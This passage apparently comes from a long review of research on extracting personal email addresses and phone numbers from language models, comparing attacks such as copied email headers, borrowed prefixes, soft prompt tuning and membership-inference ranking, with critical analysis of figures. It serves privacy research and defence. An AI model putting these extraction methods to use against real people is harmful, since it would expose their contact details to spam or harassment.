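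Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, made a more closely matched comparison. They trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model from scratch on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters, and then gave both one pass over the Enron emails. The test used 3,000 email addresses and the 100 tokens before each, leaving out prompts that contained another address. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

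1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An address counted as extractable if 10,000 attempts would give at least a 50% chance of success, which requires q to be at least about 1 in 14,400. By this generous standard, 213 addresses (7.1%) were extractable from the left-to-right model and 16 (0.5%) from the diffusion model.

The number of addresses extracted from a diffusion model depends heavily on how many blanks it fills at once. LLaDA-8B, fine-tuned in the same way, reproduced 9 addresses when it filled every blank in one step and 179 when it filled them one at a time. In a single step, the model predicts each part of an address without access to what it puts in the other blanks, so the parts often don't fit together.

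They also compared how easily the 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model restored Enron extracts and unseen messages from a 2007 spam collection. It assigned higher probabilities to the Enron text. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than Wang and Asokan's comparison, because spam also differs from office email in style.

### How close the wording has to be

Prompting with the exact sentence or two before an identifier recovers it much more often than prompting with only the last few words. In *PII-Compass* (2024), recovery of phone numbers rose steeply when the true prefix grew from 10 tokens to 25, and levelled off above 100. Handwritten prompts, such as "the phone number of" followed by the owner's name, recovered less than 0.15% of the numbers.

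*Hubble* (2025) found a similar gap using biographies of invented people, which the researchers had put into the training data. Each biography included a long random code. The models could produce the code when given all the text that came before it in the biography, but continued with a general statement when given only the person's name.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested attackers whose knowledge fell between these extremes. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical and legal conversations to which they had added invented personal details. The attacker always had the person's name, and in some tests also the redacted conversation or fewer than ten keywords about it. Each attack produced a ranked list of 50 candidates.

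For the medical conversations, the right email address was on the list 20.8% of the time with the redacted conversation, 21.0% with keywords and 15.9% with the name alone. The original text seems to matter little for these addresses, which depend strongly on the owner's name, and the model had 8 to 11% of them on its list before any fine-tuning. A date of birth can't be worked out from a name, and the right date was on the list 2.6% of the time with the redacted conversation, 0.35% with keywords and 0.2% with the name alone.

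Nazare and colleagues' English paraphrases fit this pattern, keeping 23% to 42% of the email addresses across the seven models but only 7% to 11% of the phone numbers. The harder an identifier is to guess, the more its recovery seems to depend on the original wording.

On this evidence, a stock phrase like "I can be reached at" would almost never produce a particular person's phone number, though it can still produce numbers that appear in the training data after many different phrases. An attacker without the documents would probably do better to copy their format, as Makhlouf and colleagues did with blank email headers, than to describe the identifier in new words.

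## Asking for a named person's phone number or email address

When Makhlouf and colleagues gave GPT-J blank email headers, any address in their answer key counted as a success. An attacker who wants to reach Marta Quill has a harder task, because the model must produce her number in response to her name. The attacker usually has little more than the name and none of the training text.

### Memorised but not linked to a name

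Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorising an email address from associating it with its owner. A model has memorised an address if some text from the training data makes it produce the address with greedy decoding. It can associate the address with its owner if the same happens with a prompt, usually containing the owner's name, from someone without access to the training data. A model might complete Marta's number after the exact words of her signature but give a stranger's number after "The phone number of Marta Quill is".

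They tested three sizes of GPT-Neo on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They left out Enron's own addresses, which follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name so closely that a correct answer would mean little. The first address in the next 100 tokens counted as the model's answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| What the prompt contains | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
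|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the original email | 1.11% | 5.53% | 8.80% |
| "the email address of", the name, "is" | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| The name in a copied email header | 0.22% | 0.49% | 1.24% |
| The name after five other people's names and addresses | 0.09% | 0.37% | 0.59% |
| The name and the right email domain | 0.99% | 16.55% | 11.77% |
| The name after five people with the same domain | 21.28% | 35.05% | 37.06% |

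The largest model gave 285 correct addresses with the original context, 40 with the copied header and one with the plain request. The copied header imitates the lines that an email program inserts above a quoted message, ending with the sender's name and "[mailto:". A shorter version with only the name and "[mailto:" gave no correct addresses. Huang, Shao and Chang conclude that the model was continuing a memorised sequence, since a model that had linked the name to the address should have done about equally well with both versions.

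They also tried the header on the same number of addresses that weren't in the training data. The success rate fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, so guessing addresses from names accounts for only a small part of the original success rate.

Guessing matters much more when the attacker knows the domain, for example because Marta's employer is public knowledge. The rates in the last two rows are high, but a rule that joins the first initial to the surname gets 15.75% right without any model. With five examples from the same domain, a rule that copies their most common pattern gets 46.85% right, about ten points better than the best model, so an attacker who knows where someone works has little reason to use GPT-Neo.

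Huang, Shao and Chang judged such models "relatively safe" for this reason, and because the prompts that worked best when the domain wasn't given came from the original emails. But they warned that larger models might recover more addresses.

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested that warning on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. With the copied header, the success rate rose to 2.1% for GPT-J and 3.3% for GPT-NeoX, but the plain request for an email address still got only one correct answer from GPT-NeoX. The best result for phone numbers also came from GPT-NeoX, which gave 25 correct answers for 3,101 people (0.8%) when prompted with "call", the person's name and "at".

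Of the 109 addresses GPT-NeoX got right, only 40 appeared in the training data just after the exact header prompt. Shao and colleagues attribute the other 69 to association. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's view that the header works by triggering a memorised sequence.

Both may be partly right, because a memorised header with slightly different spacing or punctuation might not count as an exact match.

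Shao and colleagues also expected a stronger link when a name and an identifier appear together often and close to each other. They combined the two in a score:

association score = sum over distance bands of (weight of the band × number of times the pair appears at that distance)

The distance is the number of characters from the start of the name to the start of the identifier. The weight is 1 for distances up to 10 characters, 0.5 up to 20, 0.25 up to 50, 0.125 up to 100, and 0.05 up to 200. In "Marta Quill, Harbour Lane Books, tel. 202-555-0147", the distance is 38, so the weight is 0.25 and 60 copies of the signature give a score of 15. Without the shop's name, the distance would be 18 and the score 30.

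Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of this score, so each further gain requires several times as many copies. For the Enron addresses, however, counting how often the name and the address occur predicted success about as well. An address in these emails nearly always appears with its owner's name, so it is hard to separate the effect of the link between name and address from the effect of repetition.

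### Adding the person's other details

Someone looking for a phone number may already have the owner's email or postal address. In *ProPILE*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023) built prompts from such details, for example "Marta Quill's email is marta@harbourlane.example. Her phone number is". They designed the method for people who want to test their own exposure. These people have all the details the prompt needs and can recognize the right answer.

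The team tested OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta whose training data included documents from The Pile. They found 10,000 people in the corpus whose name appears with a phone number, an email address and a postal address. They defined a leak as linkable if

Pr(identifier | the person's other details) > Pr(identifier)

To check this, they compared the probability of the right identifier with that of another person's identifier, chosen at random, after the same prompt. The right one was more probable on average for phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses and family relationships. For university affiliations, the difference wasn't statistically significant. This tests association well, because a model that had memorised everyone's number without linking any of them to a name would show no difference.

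Adding a phone number to the name made the model about five times as likely to produce the exact email address. For phone numbers, an extra detail more than doubled the rate. But the rates were very low, so Kim and colleagues also convert probabilities into numbers of queries. If one query produces an identifier with probability p, it takes 1/p queries on average, so a probability of 0.01% means 10,000 queries. That would put off most individuals, but a popular service answers far more queries. If 0.01% of 100 million users each tried ten times, about ten attempts would succeed.

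A company that owns the model can test it more thoroughly because it has the weights. For this case, the team used soft prompt tuning. They put 20 extra vectors in front of an ordinary prompt, where word vectors would go. Using the details of 128 people, they adjusted these vectors to make each person's phone number as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights. They then put the same vectors in front of prompts about other people.

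The paper reports an improvement from 0.0047% to 1.3% of phone numbers. The first figure is probably wrong, since 0.0047% of 10,000 people is less than one person. Elsewhere the paper lists five exact matches from a single ordinary prompt, which would be 0.05% if the test covered the same 10,000 people. The improvement would then be about 26-fold instead of almost 300-fold.

An outsider can't feed vectors into a commercial chatbot, so the team replaced each vector with the nearest real token and used the resulting text as a prompt. This prompt gave three exact matches on the same model, where the ordinary prompt gave five, and 15 on a model twice the size, where the ordinary prompt gave 14. The large gain therefore seems to require access to the model's weights.

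People who test a model for their own phone number or email address learn something if it appears, but its absence proves little because another prompt might extract it. Knowing what information a model has linked to a person also matters for legal requests to delete that information. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that removal methods can be useful only after someone has determined which facts about people a model has memorised.

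### Borrowing text about someone else

*PII-Compass* describes how an attacker can use a few leaked emails about other people when none are about the target. The attacker takes up to 100 tokens of the text that came before another person's phone number and puts them in front of the prompt about the target. If the text before the number in a leaked email is "Our printer has moved. His new number is", the full prompt is that text followed by "Contact Marta Quill at phone number".

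The experiment used GPT-J and 2,080 people from the Enron emails, each with a single phone number. The attacker had the text for 128 of them and tried to get the numbers of the other 1,952. Without borrowed text, none of the six plain questions did better than about 0.15%. (Shao and colleagues had reported 0.48% for one of these questions on the same model, but they included people with several numbers and searched a longer output.)

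With the best of the 128 borrowed texts, one query per person found the right number for 18 people (0.92%). The researchers identified the best text by looking at the results. An attacker could choose a text by testing them on people whose numbers they already know, but might not pick the same one.

Trying all 128 texts found the right number at least once for 3.89% of people. Adding the other questions and shorter versions of the texts raised this to 6.86%, or 134 people, with 2,308 queries per person. (Combining 128 texts, six questions and three lengths would give 2,304.) A single query with the target's true prefix succeeded up to about 6% of the time, so thousands of queries with borrowed prompts did only slightly better.

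Varying the wording of the question was much less effective. The team had GPT-4 write 128 different requests for a phone number, and together they succeeded for 0.92% of people. Prompts that included examples of other people's names and numbers succeeded for at most 0.36%.

*PII-Compass* explains the gain by comparing the vectors that represent whole prompts. Adding borrowed office email to the questions moved their vectors closer to those of the true prefixes, while adding computer code moved them further away. This fits the results with blank headers.

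### One right number among 2,308 answers

The 6.86% is the share of people for whom at least one of 2,308 outputs was right. The researchers could recognise that output because they already knew the correct answers.

Suppose an attacker asks for Marta's number 2,308 times and gets 300 different numbers. Hers appears four times, and the shop's main line appears 600 times. A researcher would record a success because her number appears. But an attacker who trusts the most frequent answer would call the main line, and one who calls the numbers in random order would need about 150 calls on average to reach her.

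The attacker also doesn't know whose list contains the right number. If the attacker has 300 candidate numbers for each of 1,000 people, a success rate of 6.86% means that about 69 of the lists include the right number. Calling the numbers on each list until the right person answers or the list runs out takes about 290,000 calls, or 4,200 for each person found. With one query per person and a success rate of 0.92%, 1,000 calls find about nine people, which is roughly 110 calls each. Using more queries finds about seven times as many people, but takes nearly forty times as many calls for each one.

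Some attackers can check candidates more easily. If a password-reset page shows the last two digits of Marta's number, only about three of the 300 candidates will fit. A spammer can write to every candidate email address without needing to know which one is right. Membership signals such as calibrated perplexity could also move the right number up the list, but the 6.86% doesn't depend on that ranking.

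A large budget also makes chance matches more likely. An attacker who knew the first six digits of Marta's number could try 2,308 endings without a model and would find the right one 23% of the time. The model could also succeed without linking any number to a name. If it produced the same 300 numbers for every name, and 100 of them belonged to the 1,952 people tested, it would score 5.1%. Checking how often each person's number appears in response to other people's names could detect this. ProPILE makes a similar comparison with randomly chosen identifiers, but *PII-Compass* has no such check, so its 6.86% may overstate how often the model links a name to the right number.

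### Five attacks on the same people

Nakka and colleagues compared these methods in *PII-Scope*. They classify attacks first by whether the attacker has the model's weights, and then by what the attacker knows about the training data. The attacker may know the text before the target's own identifier, the text before other people's identifiers, or other people's names and identifiers. The simplest attack needs only the target's name.

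Nakka and colleagues first had to fix the usual test set. Huang, Shao and Chang's dataset lists 3,333 people, but their addresses use only 404 domains, and the 30 most common domains cover about 45% of the people. If an attacker's examples come from the same list, they may reveal the target's domain, which often makes the rest of the address easy to guess. Nakka and colleagues therefore kept one person per domain and removed 32 whose names were too short or unclear. Of the remaining 372, they gave 64 to the attacker as examples and tested the other 308. For phone numbers, they tested 436 people.

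The table shows results for GPT-J before and after fine-tuning on the Enron emails. In every column except "one query", a person counts as a success if any query produced the right identifier.

| What the attacker has | Queries per person | Emails, one query | Emails, all queries | Phones, all queries | Emails, fine-tuned | Phones, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 11.2% |
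| The name, plus other people's identifiers as examples | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.8% | 60.4% | 13.3% |
| The same, plus the weights for soft prompt tuning | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 4.1% | 53.6% | 14.5% |
| The name, plus text before other people's identifiers | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 8.2% | 62.3% | 20.8% |
| The text before the target's own identifier | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 11.7% | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The paper's headline claim is that repeated queries increase extraction up to fivefold. This compares the 14.0% in the first row with the 2.6% found by a single query with random sampling. With greedy decoding, a single query using the copied header found 3.9% of the addresses, so the gain over the best single query is closer to 3.6-fold. For phone numbers, 256 queries with only the name found the right number for two of the 436 people.

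The extra information in the middle rows must be fairly realistic to help. When the team replaced the real emails about other people with emails that GPT-3.5 had written in the style of an energy company, the success rate dropped substantially. Even five tokens of real text, consisting of punctuation and part of an address, raised the success rate for a single query from 3.9% to 6.8% when placed in front of the copied header.

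In another experiment, the attacker added each correct address to the examples and tuned the soft prompt again. Over ten rounds, the average success rate rose from 4–7% to 8–10.5%, depending on the wording of the question. This requires the attacker to know which answers are right. Nakka and colleagues suggest checking by emailing or phoning the person, which would be slow and might alert the targets.

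Fine-tuning had a larger effect than any change of prompt. Nakka and colleagues trained GPT-J for two passes on 80% of about 530,000 Enron messages. With only the name in the prompt, 256 queries extracted 58.1% of the email addresses, four times as many as before fine-tuning. They extracted only 11.2% of the phone numbers, whereas prompting with the true prefix extracted 62.3%. The fine-tuned model had therefore memorised many phone numbers that it rarely produced when given the owner's name.

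Fine-tuning can also bring back links between names and addresses that a model no longer readily reveals. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on model-generated name-and-address pairs. Recovery of the target addresses rose from 42% to 63%, but only if the model had seen those addresses before.

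## Tests of whether an identifier was remembered or guessed

When a model produces someone's email address in response to their name, it may have memorised the address or guessed it from the name. In January 2026, Luo and colleagues argued that such guesses explain most reported leaks, and that studies that count them as memorisation overstate the privacy risk. They proposed counting a recovered identifier as evidence of memorisation only if the prompt contained few clues to it.

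### Scoring how much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues calculate cue overlap, their measure of this, as follows:

cue overlap = length of the longest run of characters that the identifier shares with the prompt ÷ length of the identifier

The software first converts both texts to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, it keeps only the digits. It splits an email address at the @ sign, drops the ending (such as ".com"), scores the two parts separately, and averages the scores, weighted by the length of each part.

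Suppose the prompt is "name: Marta Quill, email:" and her address is marta@harbourlane.example. The prompt contains all five letters of "marta", so that part scores 1. The longest run it shares with the eleven letters of "harbourlane" is "ar", from "Marta", so that part scores 2/11. The whole address scores

(5 × 1 + 11 × 2/11) ÷ 16 = 0.44

If the prompt also mentions Harbour Lane Books, the score rises to 1. The prompt still doesn't include the fact that Marta uses only her first name, or what comes after the last dot, so the model has to guess or remember both.

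A prompt with only Marta's name scores 0 for her phone number because it contains no digits. A prompt ending in "fax 202-555-0148, tel." scores 0.9 for 202-555-0147 because the two numbers share their first nine of ten digits.

### Recovery in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues collected the names, email addresses and phone numbers of about 49,000 people from mC4, a public collection of web text in many languages. They tested three models trained on it, giving each the 100 tokens before an identifier. Each model had one attempt per identifier, using greedy decoding and generating at most 15 tokens.

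| Model size | Emails recovered | Overlap, recovered | Overlap, not recovered | Phones recovered | Overlap, recovered | Overlap, not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 111 (0.23%) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 17 (0.03%) | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 364 (0.75%) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 91 (0.19%) | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 13 billion | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When the team kept only the cases with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers immediately followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. Half of the largest model's 118 phone numbers were French, and the team attributes this to the many near-duplicate numbers in the French data.

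The paper says that the models produced phone numbers "exclusively" at high overlap, but its tables for individual languages show a few exceptions. The largest model recovered an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33, and the middle model recovered a Lithuanian number with no overlap at all. These few cases among 49,000 people don't weaken the argument much. The short output and single attempt matter more, because they would also hide some memorised identifiers. In *PII-Scope*, sampling many continuations of the true prefix recovered nearly twice as many addresses as a single greedy attempt.

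The team also asked for each person's details by name, using six prompts translated into each language. The largest model gave the correct email address for 172 of about 290,000 requests. Of these addresses, 143 were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign was almost always the person's name. The model also got 12 phone numbers right, all of them Russian, and each of those prompts had included an email address containing the phone number's digits. When the team used English prompts for every language, the number of correct email addresses rose to 307, of which 273 were at Gmail. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email" in the English prompts makes the model more likely to write "gmail".

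The last set of prompts gave no personal cues. They were requests such as "Please list some phone numbers", followed by a country code. After 20,000 outputs per language for each type of identifier, the largest model had produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. The paper calls this leakage negligible because only about 0.3% of the strings were real. But the model recovered far fewer phone numbers, 118, from the exact preceding text. Cue overlap can't explain the 2,074 numbers, but chance might, because random guesses would be right just as often if the list used for checking contained one in every 360 possible numbers.

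### How often a blind guess would be right

For the Enron emails, it is possible to work out roughly what chance would produce. In the experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, GPT-Neo wrote 939 distinct strings in the format of a phone number per run, and the answer key held 27,262 numbers. A US number has a three-digit area code and a three-digit exchange, neither of which starts with 0 or 1, and then four more digits. That allows 800 × 800 × 10,000, or 6.4 billion, numbers. If the 939 strings had been uniformly random, the expected number of matches would have been

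939 × 27,262 ÷ 6,400,000,000 = 0.004

The actual average was 15, so GPT-Neo was not writing random digits. This doesn't prove that it had memorised anyone's number, though, because a company's phone numbers tend to share their first six digits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the key contains 2,000 of the 10,000 possible numbers that start with one company's six digits. If 75 of the 939 strings start with those six digits and end in four random ones, about 15 of them will match, even though the model has memorised only the six shared digits.

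A fairer baseline would therefore take each generated number and ask how full its exchange is:

expected matches = sum over the generated numbers of (key numbers with the same first six digits ÷ 10,000)

Makhlouf and colleagues don't calculate how many phone numbers guessing could explain, but their repetition results allow a rough estimate. A guess at the last four digits is as likely to match a number that occurs once in the training data as one that occurs fifty times. Across all their runs, the models produced about 1.5% of the phone numbers that occur one to five times. If all of those were lucky guesses, and guessing worked equally well on every number in the key, it would account for about 420 of the 1,091 phone numbers recovered. Memorisation would be the obvious explanation for the other 670 or so. If the most repeated numbers belong mainly to staff on the company's own exchange,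 however, guesses would succeed more often on them, and memorisation would account for fewer.

### Identifiers the model has never seen

Calculations like these depend on assumptions about how a model guesses. Researchers can measure guessing directly by testing the model on identifiers that were not in its training data, which it can only get right by guessing. Subtracting this success rate from the rate for identifiers that were in the training data gives an estimate of how much memorisation adds.

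Luo and colleagues compared seen identifiers with unseen ones, using 16,826 further cases collected in the same way but excluding every email address that occurred in the training data. The recovery rate rose with cue overlap for both groups and was nearly the same at each level of overlap. The model's probability for the correct identifier followed the same pattern. If the models had memorised many of these people's details, they should have recovered seen identifiers more often than unseen ones with the same overlap.

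This is the best evidence in the paper. The models almost never succeeded at low overlap, which shows that they needed help from the prompt, but doesn't show that their successes at high overlap were guesses. The unseen cases suggest that most of those successes were guesses. They can't rule out a small amount of memorisation, because a few dozen memorised addresses among 527 would hardly change the curve.

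The same kind of comparison suggests much less guessing for the Enron emails. Judging by GPT-Neo's success with addresses outside its training data, guessing would explain only about 15% of its correct answers in Huang, Shao and Chang's test with a copied email header. Wang and Asokan instead tested the diffusion model LLaDA before and after fine-tuning it on Enron messages, and it filled in 1.4% of the hidden email addresses before and 40.5% afterwards. So the models trained on the Enron emails seem to have been mostly remembering, while those trained on mC4 seem to have been mostly guessing.

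### Can a score tell seen text from unseen text?

An attacker has no list of correct answers and no set of unseen identifiers, so they have to rely on membership signals such as calibrated perplexity. Researchers usually rate a signal by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen text from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than a randomly chosen unseen text. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect signal.

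Luo and colleagues tested eight signals on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, in 25 of the languages. Half of the passages came from the training data. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60, but these are slightly inflated because the team flipped any result below 0.5, so that 0.48 became 0.52. With about 1,000 passages per language, a useless signal would average about 0.515 under this rule. For the largest model, at a cutoff that wrongly accepted 1% of the unseen passages, the signals identified only 1.3% to 1.7% of the passages from its training data. The signal designed for this purpose, which compares a passage with copies in which only the personal details differ, was no better than using a reference model.

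Results for ordinary text are much the same. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five signals on Pythia models trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile. On samples from the whole corpus, the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.51 for the signal that compares a text with altered neighbours to 0.56 for the one that uses a reference model. Of the individual sources they tested, only computer code ever produced an AUC above 0.6.

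"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. A model is trained on an enormous amount of text about once, so most documents leave little trace. Also, a document that was not in the training data usually shares some text with it. In unseen medical papers from The Pile's test set, on average 41% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

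Duan and colleagues also found that some earlier studies probably reported much better results because they took their unseen texts from after the model's training data ended. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia, comparing articles from before March 2020 with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC of the reference-model signal rose from 0.58 to 0.80 for the same model. The signal was now partly detecting the age of the text. Tests on identifiers could easily go wrong in the same way. A model trained on the Enron emails would probably assign French phone numbers a lower probability than Houston ones whether or not it had memorised any, so the unseen numbers should come from Enron messages that were left out of training.

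### A test with 128 reference models

The signals may be weak only because they take little compute. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on web text, the largest with about a billion parameters. For each attack they used 128 reference models, each trained on a different random half of the same collection, so about half of them were trained on any given document. The attack checks whether the target model's predictions for the document are more like those of the reference models trained on it or those of the rest.

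Hardly anyone could afford to run this test against a commercial model, so the results suggest an upper limit on how well cheaper signals can work. When the target model was trained for one pass on the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.70 at every model size. For the billion-parameter model it was 0.55.

Hayes and colleagues then looked at the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data. The attack was right about 713 of them, where chance would give about 500. They estimated how easily someone could extract those 713 by prompting the model with a document's first 50 tokens and sampling the next 50. The easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A high score can therefore correctly indicate that a model has seen a text, even if the model is very unlikely to write it.

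In the attack with context prompts, the model has already written the candidate, and the attacker only needs to know whether it is real. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) come closest to testing this in *EL-MIA*. They trained Pythia models on sentences containing labelled personal details, then made a copy of each sentence with one detail replaced by a random one of the same type. They tested whether the signal could distinguish the original from the altered copy.

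After one pass through the sentences, four standard signals had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.54. Satvaty and colleagues got 0.55 to 0.64 with a new method that compares each candidate with five others of the same type and measures how well the model predicts the words that follow. With the best method for each type, the largest model's AUC was 0.65 for URLs, 0.63 for email addresses and 0.58 for phone numbers.

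With the billion-parameter model, the new method's AUC was 0.64 when the false detail had never appeared in training and 0.61 when it had appeared in a different sentence. If the model had only recognised details it had seen before, the second figure should have been close to 0.5. Most of the signal must therefore have come from the model linking a detail to its sentence.

An AUC of about 0.6 is still not much use to an attacker. With a cutoff that wrongly accepted 5% of the false details, the new method recognised about 11% of the true ones. GPT-Neo produced 939 phone-like strings, of which 15 were in the key. A test this accurate would keep about 2 of those 15 and 46 of the others, raising the share of verified numbers on the attacker's list from 1.6% to about 3.5%. The real share might be higher, because a number a model writes unprompted is probably better memorised than the average number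 in its training data.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests do work on large language models if the tester pools scores from several documents. Pooling could help someone check whether a developer trained on a whole archive, but it doesn't help an attacker decide whether a single phone number is real.

### Why ranking worked on GPT-2

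These results are compatible with the 2021 attack on GPT-2, in which the best ranking yielded 67 memorised samples out of 100, because that attack was an easier test of the signals. Carlini and colleagues looked only near the top of each ranking, where only the most strongly memorised text has to stand out. AUC averages over all the texts in a test, and most of those left hardly any trace in the model. A signal can therefore be nearly useless for a typical document and still identify a licence or a news story that the model has memorised.

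Phone numbers are harder because they are more like the random-looking strings that the GPT-2 rankings seldom turned up. An attacker with 10,000 candidates also has to separate real phone numbers from invented ones in similar sentences, which Carlini and colleagues didn't have to do.

Huang and colleagues ranked by calibrated perplexity under better conditions, because their model was trained on the private archive last. Hayes and colleagues found that documents are usually easier to identify when a model is trained on them late or more than once. For one 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten.

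Fine-tuning also makes it easy to find a good reference model. If a company fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can use the original as the reference, and any difference between the two comes from the company's text. To test a model's original training data, the attacker would ideally use a reference trained on the same kind of text but none of the same documents. Duan and colleagues note that such a model is hard to find because developers all collect their data from the same web. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly.

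It isn't clear how much each of these advantages contributes. Satvaty and colleagues also trained their models on the private text last, and the standard signals still did little better than chance after one pass. They didn't try the original Pythia as a reference model, so their experiment doesn't show how well Huang and colleagues' signal would have worked. Ranking helped Wang and Asokan choose among candidates from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2, but their attacker also had the text after the gap.

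### Objections to the overlap test

Makhlouf and colleagues count correct guesses as leaks, and someone who starts getting spam is affected the same way whether the model remembered their address or guessed it. But the distinction affects which remedies work, since deleting Marta's emails from the training data won't stop a model from guessing marta@harbourlane.example. It also affects how much of the harm to attribute to the model, because an attacker who knows someone's email domain can often guess the address without a model.

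The overlap test also excludes memorised addresses along with the guesses. If Marta's address appears two hundred times in the training data, a model may well have memorised it. But her name and her employer's will usually appear just before it, so the overlap is close to 1 and the test excludes it. This problem is serious for work email addresses, which tend to contain both names, but much smaller for phone numbers, whose average overlap in mC4 was only 0.18.

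Luo and colleagues repeated part of their study with GPT-J and the Enron emails, with less clear results. GPT-J recovered 333 email addresses from the text that preceded them. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the addresses it failed to recover, about half the gap in the mC4 results. They take this to confirm that cues drive the leak there too. But they report no comparison with unseen addresses for these emails, and Huang, Shao and Chang's comparison suggests the opposite.

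Repetition most likely explains the difference, since it strongly affects what leaks from the Enron emails. Luo and colleagues break down their results by language and overlap, but not by how often each identifier occurs. If most of the people in their sample appear on only one or two web pages, the two studies' results may not conflict much. The largest mC4 model recovered 0.23% of phone numbers from the exact preceding text, and Makhlouf and colleagues' models produced only 1.4% of the phone numbers that occur once, even after 315,000 outputs. Sorting the mC4 identifiers by number of copies, and comparing the most repeated ones with unseen ones, would settle much of the dispute.

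## Which identifier types leak most

Email addresses are easier to guess than phone numbers, and most experiments extract more of them. But most collections of text also contain more email addresses. Dividing each count by the number of identifiers of that type in the text often changes which type leaks most.

### Counts and leak rates

Most papers give either counts or percentages for each type, but not both. The figures missing from the papers were calculated for this table from the totals they report.

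| Experiment | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Other type | Largest count | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: fine-tuned GPT-2 with private datastore | 23 of 758 (3.0%) | 25 of 1,621 (1.5%) | URLs: 6 of 1,396 (0.4%) | Phones | Emails |
| Keum and colleagues: fine-tuned Phi-2 | 6,079 of 75,307 (8.1%) | 2,954 of 19,228 (15.4%) | | Emails | Phones |
| Makhlouf and colleagues: all 63 runs | 1,843 of 86,689 (2.1%) | 1,091 of 27,262 (4.0%) | | Emails | Phones |
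| Subramani and colleagues: Pythia-6.9B, true prefix | 42 of 214 (19.6%) | 6 of 142 (4.2%) | IP addresses: 18 of 127 (14.2%) | Emails | Emails |
| Nazare and colleagues: GPT-J, true prefix | 726 of 4,695 (15.5%) | 495 of 3,000 (16.5%) | Twitter handles: 1,020 of 9,005 (11.3%) | Handles | Phones |
| Luo and colleagues: largest mC4 model, true prefix | 527 of about 49,000 (1.1%) | 118 of about 49,000 (0.2%) | | Emails | Emails |

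The type with the largest count also has the highest rate in only two of the six experiments.

Some of these leads depend on the set-up. In Huang and colleagues' leakiest set-up, 25 phone numbers and 23 email addresses leaked, but more email addresses than phone numbers leaked in the other two set-ups that leaked anything. Email addresses leaked at a higher rate in all three, at 1.8%, 2.1% and 3.0%, compared with 0.7%, 0.7% and 1.5% for phone numbers.

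Subramani and colleagues publish percentages without counts, but the percentages are consistent with 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses, 61 phone numbers without a country code and 81 with one, which add up to the 483 identifiers they checked by hand. The 3.3% rate for phone numbers without a country code therefore appears to rest on 2 cases out of 61, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 11%. Including phone numbers with a country code gives 6 of 142, with an interval of roughly 2% to 9%, which is still clearly below the rate for email addresses. But there are too few data to support the paper's claim that larger models are no better at reproducing phone numbers, since models of all six sizes recovered between one and three of the 61 without a country code.

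Nazare and colleagues write that Twitter handles leak "at far higher rates" than email addresses, and email addresses more than phone numbers. Their counts mostly follow that order, but they tested three times as many handles as phone numbers. As a percentage of the identifiers tested, phone numbers leak most in five of the seven models when the prompt is the original English text. Email addresses leak most in the two GPT-Neo models, and handles in none. The gap between phone numbers and email addresses is small enough to be chance in GPT-J, but not in Llama-3.2-3B. That model leaked 12.9% of phone numbers, 7.0% of email addresses and 6.1% of handles.

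### What the count is divided by

Three of the experiments in the table used the Enron emails, but their results differ on which type has the higher rate. Their answer keys contain very different proportions of email addresses and phone numbers. Huang and colleagues' key has about one email address for every two phone numbers, while Makhlouf and colleagues' has three addresses for every phone number and Keum and colleagues' has four.

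Email headers, which Huang and colleagues removed, probably explain much of this difference. A header can list dozens of recipients, some of whom may appear nowhere else.

Suppose the emails at Harbour Lane Books contain four phone numbers and four email addresses in staff signatures, plus the email addresses of 40 customers in the "To:" lines. A model trained on the emails leaks two of the phone numbers, two staff addresses and one customer's address. It leaks more email addresses than phone numbers (three against two), but a larger share of the phone numbers (50% against 7%). If the researchers leave the "To:" lines out of the answer key, both rates are 50%.

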